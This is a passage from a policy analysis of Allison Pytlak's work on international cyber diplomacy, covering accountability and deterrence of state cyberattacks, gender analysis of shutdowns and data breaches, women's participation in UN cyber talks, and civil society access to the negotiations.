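| Weapons of mass destruction: the matrices for Security Council Resolution 1540 | Decker and Rauhut | List each state's obligations and help it show what it has done |
| Outer space: Artemis Accords and training schemes | Malekos Smith | Build capacity and shared practice |
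| Ozone: Montreal Protocol | Decker and Rauhut | Use incentives and expert panels to help countries with different means reduce risk |
| Human rights: Universal Periodic Review | Celorio | Have states review one another on digital threats to rights |
| Data protection: the EU's GDPR | Iriye | Set precise terms and enforce them uniformly across borders |
| Private security: Montreux Document and industry code | Siebens and Buzatu | Clarify the duties of states and companies |
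| Governance: African Peer Review Mechanism | Makumane | Add cybersecurity to regional reviews |
| Markets: insurance, ratings and liability | Decker | Give companies a financial reason to improve security |
| Telecommunications: the ITU's security index and support for response teams | Pytlak and Lad | Assess readiness and help states build it |

The report distinguishes negative accountability, in which violations are punished, from positive accountability, in which states are asked to show that they are meeting their obligations. Most of the ten models are better suited to positive accountability. A government can show reviewers that it has an emergency response team, but it is unlikely to report that it secretly hacked a foreign power company.

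Pytlak and Siebens recommend combining several mechanisms, but warn that too many could create loopholes and mixed messages. They deliberately don't rank the options by feasibility. They say everything depends on political will, and admit they found no perfect formula for creating it. States were more willing to discuss problems that didn't implicate them, such as cybercrime and commercial spyware, so Pytlak and Siebens suggest starting there. That suggestion is more useful than the appeals to political will in the 2022 reports on autonomous weapons, because it at least identifies where some will exists.

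### How accountability might deter attacks

A shorter paper from September 2024, *Deterrence and Accountability*, says states can deter cyberattacks by shaping norms, punishing bad behaviour, or denying attackers success. As an example of punishment, the European Union had by then sanctioned 12 people or organisations over cyberattacks. The Stimson Center published the paper under Pytlak's name, but the author biography describes only Taylor Grossman of the Institute for Security and Technology, so the paper may not reflect Pytlak's own views.

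*Beyond Denial*, by Siebens and Pytlak with research support from Kathleen Scoggin, is a safer guide. Microsoft funded the work, and the report cites the company's figure of 600 million blocked attacks a day as evidence of the threat. The figure measures attempted attacks on Microsoft's customers, not the harm attacks cause.

Siebens and Pytlak argue that governments rely too heavily on defence and recovery. An army loses soldiers and equipment when it fails to take a position, but a hacker who fails to break into a network loses little and may learn how its defences work. Good defences are still worth having, but attackers can keep trying until something works.

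Their eight recommendations are for governments to:

- state which actions they want to deter and how they might respond;
- agree on standards of evidence for attribution;
- clarify how international law applies;
- prepare lawful and proportionate penalties;
- coordinate with allies;
- enforce cybercrime law across borders;
- invest in defence;
- work more closely with companies.

The first of these is the most disputed. Many governments keep their red lines vague, hoping that uncertainty will make attackers cautious. Siebens and Pytlak think vagueness encourages attackers to probe until somebody reacts. But it has an advantage, since a precise line shows attackers how far they can go without punishment. Their case is strongest for acts that a government would definitely punish, and weaker for the many intrusions it would tolerate because it carries out similar ones itself.

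The threat assessment covers AI in one paragraph and makes no recommendation specific to it. Siebens and Pytlak wrote in October 2025 that AI was helping both attackers and defenders and that its net effect was unclear. They cited China's use of generative AI in influence operations, Russia's use of synthetic media, and Iranian and North Korean work on AI-assisted deception such as targeted phishing. The 2024 report's preference for regulating behaviour would still apply, because an attack on a hospital breaks the same norm whether a person or an AI system carries it out.

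### One attack, from detection to response

At a Geneva workshop in May 2026, Pytlak and Christopher Painter of the Cyber Policy Group led a discussion of a fictional case described in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026). In the scenario, attackers flood the public websites of several large cities with traffic for several weeks. Residents can't reliably check transport schedules, make municipal payments or book health appointments, and disinformation about the disruption spreads online. The published summary lists the questions participants discussed but doesn't settle on a response. *Beyond Denial* suggests how a government might work through such a case.

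Technicians restore the services while investigators, probably with help from private companies, trace the attack to a group abroad. The investigators then have to establish whether a foreign government directed or controlled the group. If it did, that government is responsible for any breach of international law. If the group acted alone, the victim may still be able to complain that the foreign government knowingly let it operate. If the attackers are ordinary criminals, police cooperation or a civil lawsuit is the better route.

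The victim's government next has to say which rule the attackers broke. The health booking system is more likely to count as critical infrastructure than a page of bus times. The disruption would be hard to describe as an armed attack, so the government probably couldn't use military force in self-defence. It could protest privately, accuse the attacker publicly alongside its allies, or impose sanctions. If the attack broke international law, the government could also respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful and can't involve force.

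Whether any of this deters the next attack depends on the attacker's calculation. In simple terms, a rational attacker holds back when

*chance of punishment × cost of punishment > expected gain*

Suppose the attacking government values the disruption at 10 and sanctions would do it 20 worth of harm. If it expects a one-in-four chance of punishment, the expected harm is 5 and the attack is still worthwhile. At three in four, the expected harm is 15 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Better attribution and more consistent penalties could raise the chance of punishment that much. But if the sanctions fall on officers who never travel and have no money abroad, they may do the government almost no harm, in which case even certain attribution won't deter it.

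The workshop's panellists thought public accusations were useful to victims and domestic audiences, but that their effect on attackers was unclear and possibly weakening. Participants also discussed whether being named might give attackers credibility.

### Are the talks overpraised, and do penalties work?

Joe Devanny, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, argued in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) that the reaction to the working group's final report was out of proportion to its results. He described the norms as mostly obvious statements that states routinely flout. He thought capacity-building was probably cyber diplomacy's greatest tangible success, but noted that the United States and Britain were cutting their assistance. He expected more progress from smaller groups of countries than from the UN.

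Pytlak shares much of this criticism, and had also warned about diluted agreements, duplicated work and endless procedural debate. She and Devanny differ on the value of continued talks. She thinks the UN is the only place where countries with very different views on cyberspace engage with one another, and that the process has brought many countries outside the West into the debate. Devanny doubts that the agreements diplomats reach there control what soldiers and spies do. Siebens and Pytlak partly concede this, writing that defence ministries and intelligence agencies may not always be aware of their governments' UN commitments. Devanny gives a less forgiving explanation, that these agencies often defend their own interests. If he is right, a checklist would help governments that want to comply but do little to restrain the others.

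Devanny also observes that publicly attributing cyber operations has done little to curb the states named. Siebens and colleagues largely agree, reporting that countries named in past statements don't appear to have meaningfully reduced their activity. The United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over cyber operations since 2015. Siebens and Pytlak blame inconsistent penalties and weak enforcement for the limited effect. They also point out that the most severe attacks remain rare, which may mean that some deterrence works. It may also mean that states have little to gain from such attacks in peacetime. Siebens and Pytlak acknowledge that current methods could either be failing or need more time, and they call for more research on sanctions. Without that research, their claim that stronger accountability would deter attacks is plausible but unproven.

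They also say that policymakers often avoid serious penalties because the benefits of cyber deterrence rarely outweigh the drawbacks, yet they call the present situation unacceptably harmful. Both can be true if the government that punishes an attacker bears most of the drawbacks while many other countries share the benefits. That would be a good reason for the joint responses they recommend, although governments would have to risk retaliation over attacks on others.

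## Why does she want gender analysis and civil society in these talks?

Pytlak argues that women should take part in security negotiations on equal terms with men. She also argues that cyber operations harm people differently depending on their gender, so governments that ignore gender will miss some of the harm. Either claim could be true without the other. An all-male delegation could read the evidence on data breaches and act on it. Women would still have a right to take part even if every cyberattack harmed everyone equally. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also treats unequal participation as a separate problem, though it thinks the imbalance makes gendered harm more likely.

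Her case for civil society access depends partly on the claim about harm, because non-governmental organisations gathered much of the evidence for it.

### How shutdowns affect women

In *Why Gender Matters in International Cyber Security*, Brown and Pytlak (2020) tried to fill a gap in earlier research, which had covered online abuse and the shortage of women in technology jobs but contained little about operations between states. Canada commissioned the study, and WILPF published it with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an internet rights network.

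To study internet shutdowns, they listed every documented case from 2018 and interviewed people with knowledge of seven countries. A shutdown usually cuts off everyone in an area, but the consequences differ for women and men. In Pakistan's tribal areas, women who studied online had to drop out, while men could still go to school. In Cameroon and Ethiopia, women lost the WhatsApp and Telegram groups where they sold household goods. In *Download in Progress*, a 2023 Stimson Center article, Pytlak added the example of Iran, where restrictions on Instagram especially harmed women because they own a high percentage of the businesses that depend on it.

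The interviews show how the harm can differ, but not by how much. Everyone interviewed about shutdowns was a woman, except one queer person from Iran, so the study has no comparison group of men. Brown and Pytlak say their cases are not representative. They also extrapolate from shutdowns that governments impose on their own people to attacks from abroad, such as the one that took Liberia offline in 2016. That seems reasonable for lost income, since a trader loses the same sales whoever cuts the connection. It is less certain for fear and isolation, because some interviewees described shutdowns during protests, when police violence was also a danger.

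### What the analysis adds after a data breach

In July 2016 the city of São Paulo exposed the names, addresses, medical details and other personal data of an estimated 650,000 public health patients. An ordinary incident report would give the number of records, the type of data and the cause, and would probably rate the breach as serious on those facts alone.

A gender analysis starts with identifying whose records were exposed. Almost all referred to women at some point in a pregnancy, and they included 4,237 abortions and 181 recent stillbirths. The next step is working out what someone could do with the information. Brown and Pytlak write that abortion is illegal in Brazil, so the breach exposed women and their doctors to possible prosecution. This is a little too simple, because Brazilian law allows abortion after rape or to save the woman's life, and the Portuguese word *aborto* can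 also mean a miscarriage. The number of women at legal risk was therefore probably lower than 4,237, but even a woman who had broken no law might have had reason to fear her partner or family.

This should change how the city responds. It would have a reason to warn these women first, and to do it discreetly, since a letter to a shared address could reveal what they wanted to keep private. It would also have to explain why it still held records from 2001 to 2007 in a form that could leak.

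The same approach can show how apparently harmless data could be dangerous. Brown and Pytlak cite a WikiLeaks release that included the addresses of almost all adult women in Turkey. WikiLeaks did not appear to be trying to put women at risk. A leaked address is a nuisance for most people, but it could be fatal for a woman hiding from a violent former husband.

A good privacy analyst might reach the same conclusions without mentioning gender, by asking who is in the data and who might want to hurt them. Brown and Pytlak also agree that gender is only one factor, alongside others such as income and location. When a Chilean hospital system left more than three million health records open, it exposed people living with HIV as well as women and girls who had asked for the morning-after pill. But making gender a standard part of the analysis means that someone checks for it every time.

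The link to international security is weaker for disinformation. Much of the study's evidence comes from domestic politics, such as the fake sexual videos of women politicians that circulated before Georgia's 2016 elections. Brown and Pytlak accept that such campaigns become relevant to international cybersecurity when they influence events in another country or target foreign nationals, and acknowledge having fewer examples of this. One is a Russian operation from 2014 that impersonated black feminists in the United States.

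They recommend that governments and companies hold as little personal data as possible, that incident responders learn to recognise gendered effects, and that states define critical infrastructure by what people depend on. In 2023 Pytlak also called on states to adapt the Women, Peace and Security agenda, which the UN Security Council launched in 2000, to digital threats. A month earlier she had published another article, *Exploring Human-Centric Cyber Security*, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade. WILPF took a similar position. Reaching Critical Will says it wants the humanitarian and human rights impact of cyber operations to guide the talks, not come second to national security.

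### Women in the negotiations

Brown and Pytlak argue for participation mainly on grounds of fairness. Cybersecurity affects everyone, they say, so women should have an equal chance to shape decisions about it. They warn against assuming that women have particular natural qualities. They also argue that diversity makes policy more effective, but the evidence for this is less direct. An analysis of 98 peace agreements found that those negotiated with women's participation were more likely to contain provisions on gender. Brown and Pytlak infer that cyber talks also need women if the results are to reflect women's needs. But governments that include women in peace talks may already care more about gender, and peace talks are very different from negotiations over voluntary cyber norms.

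They also interviewed five women who worked in cyber policy and heard about problems that counting the women in the room would not reveal. One woman sometimes asked a male colleague to repeat her points because she felt nobody was hearing her. Another said people regularly assumed she reported to an older man who in fact reported to her.

The best-known remedy is the Women in Cyber Fellowship, which a group of governments launched in February 2020. It trains women diplomats and helps them attend UN cyber negotiations with their national delegations. *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*, a page from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, says the current edition has supported over 120 women from 55 underrepresented, small and developing states. It lists seven sponsoring governments, including the United States. The policy institute interface lists the same governments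 except the United States in its account of a training session, and says the fellowship now covers the Global Mechanism.

Women's share of participants and statements has risen since the early UN talks.

| UN cyber talks | Measure | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Six expert groups over 15 years (average) | Participants | 20% |
| First OEWG, September 2019 | Participants | 32% |
| First OEWG, February 2020 | Participants | 39% |
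| First OEWG, February 2020 | Statements | 42% |
| Second OEWG, first session, 2021 | Statements | 37% |
| Second OEWG, final session, July 2025 | Statements | 54% |

*Mainstreaming Gender in Cybersecurity* (Pytlak, Steinbrecher and colleagues, 2026) presents the increase during the second OEWG as evidence that the fellowship works. Women made more than half the statements at six of the OEWG's eleven sessions. But the fellowship had started in 2020, so the 37 per cent in 2021 is not a pre-fellowship baseline. Measured from February 2020, the rise is 12 points instead of 17. Other efforts were under way too, including the UN Secretary-General's commitment to equal numbers of women and men on expert groups.

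The February 2020 session gives a more direct estimate. Women made 119 of the 280 statements. EU Cyber Direct's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship* says fellows made 15 per cent "of them", which could mean about 18 statements (15 per cent of the women's) or 42 (15 per cent of the total). If men would otherwise have delivered those statements, the fellowship raised women's share by about 6 or 15 points, respectively, either of which is substantial for a programme that had only just begun.

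None of these figures shows that policy changed. Diplomats usually deliver positions that their governments have approved, so a woman may read the same text a man would have read. The session at which women made 54 per cent of the statements also adopted the final report that left out the checklist for carrying out the cyber norms. In a 2024 study, described in the 2026 compendium, Pytlak looked at whether cyber forums with more women produced policies that took account of gender. All the forums she surveyed had included gender in their work, but some had no way to assess whether anyone acted on the results or what difference they made.

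The compendium says the fellowship indirectly helped bring gender into OEWG discussions and documents, but it doesn't trace specific wording to individual fellows. A better test would compare countries that sent fellows with similar countries that didn't, and check whether their incident procedures or national strategies changed afterwards. An independent evaluator should probably do this, because Canada co-sponsors the fellowship and funded both the 2020 study and the compendium, while Australia, another sponsor, compiled the figures on women's statements.

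The compendium draws on workshops and surveys, and 89 practitioners took part in the discussions. It says its findings don't represent the authors' own positions. Participants wanted organisers to track policy effects as well as the number of people trained. They also reported that some people in multilateral settings see work on gender as a western initiative. Chile had reduced this scepticism by presenting its gender data in neutral, technical terms.

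### Is there bias in systems that target people?

A weapon that searches for people has to sort them by features it can detect, such as body shape, clothing or movement. If its training data include few women, it may identify women less accurately. If most men of fighting age are labelled as combatants in the data, it may wrongly target civilian men. In both cases, the weapon's mistakes would harm some groups more than others.

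Pytlak makes parts of this argument in her gender research, but she doesn't apply it to weapons there. In 2020 she and Brown wrote that data collection and surveillance often rely on fixed categories of male and female, and that technology reflects its developers' biases. The compendium reports research on algorithmic bias, but its examples are civilian, such as hiring software trained on decades of mostly male leaders and credit scoring that counts career breaks against women. For military systems, it refers readers to a report by the Geneva security institute DCAF and the Canadian Red Cross.

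The argument would only partly support her case for a treaty, because developers could reduce some of the bias with better data and testing, and a state could then claim to have solved the problem. Only the ethical objection to machines selecting human targets would remain.

### Who can get into the room

UN cyber talks and the CCW exclude organisations in different ways. At the second OEWG, groups with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could register for formal sessions. Other groups had to apply, and any member state could block an application by objecting, without having to say why publicly. Pytlak wrote for the Stimson Center in 2025 that groups that couldn't get accredited especially valued the side events and panel discussions around the meetings. These let experts meet diplomats, but an excluded group still couldn't address the formal session.

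At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2022, Russia objected to any civil society presence. According to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022), the formal meeting ended at six on Friday evening with states still divided over the GGE's schedule for 2023. Delegates moved to another room to continue informally, without a live stream or interpreters. Russia then insisted that civil society leave, as it had in July. Several states again defended the campaigners, but this time the chair gave way and asked the campaigners to leave. The delegates negotiated for several hours before agreeing to the ten days Russia wanted.

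This is the campaign's own account, and its author was not neutral about the result. It doesn't show that the campaigners' presence would have changed the outcome, since Russia could block a longer schedule whoever was in the room. But their absence left the public without an independent record of how the other states came to give way.

Pytlak argued for civil society participation as part of her job at WILPF, and her later work gives practical reasons for it. Non-governmental actors create, own and operate much of the technology under discussion. Legal experts outside government have helped states work out how international law applies in cyberspace. Civil society groups also collect information that governments don't. APC began counting women at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2011, and the count later became part of the forum's official reporting. By contrast, Brown and Pytlak report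 that when INTERPOL countries were asked to give cybercrime assessment missions participation figures, none could break them down by gender.

Stop Killer Robots gives no reason for Russia's objection. Governments that want to limit access commonly argue that states should negotiate security agreements because states have to carry them out, and that diplomats compromise more easily without an audience. The second argument has some force late at night, when a delegation may need to retreat from a position it defended publicly that afternoon, but it is a poor reason to keep an organisation out of a formal session that the UN broadcasts anyway. Neither argument justifies letting one government exclude a group that every other state is willing to hear.

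Pytlak called the Global Mechanism's access rules "somewhat improved but not perfect", though her assessment didn't list the changes. A single objection can apparently still keep out a group without consultative status. Outside institutions do have some access; a speaker from a Moscow university addressed the July 2026 plenary. Pytlak wants experts to be able to contribute early enough to affect the discussion. This will matter most in the thematic groups, where states are supposed to do the detailed work.
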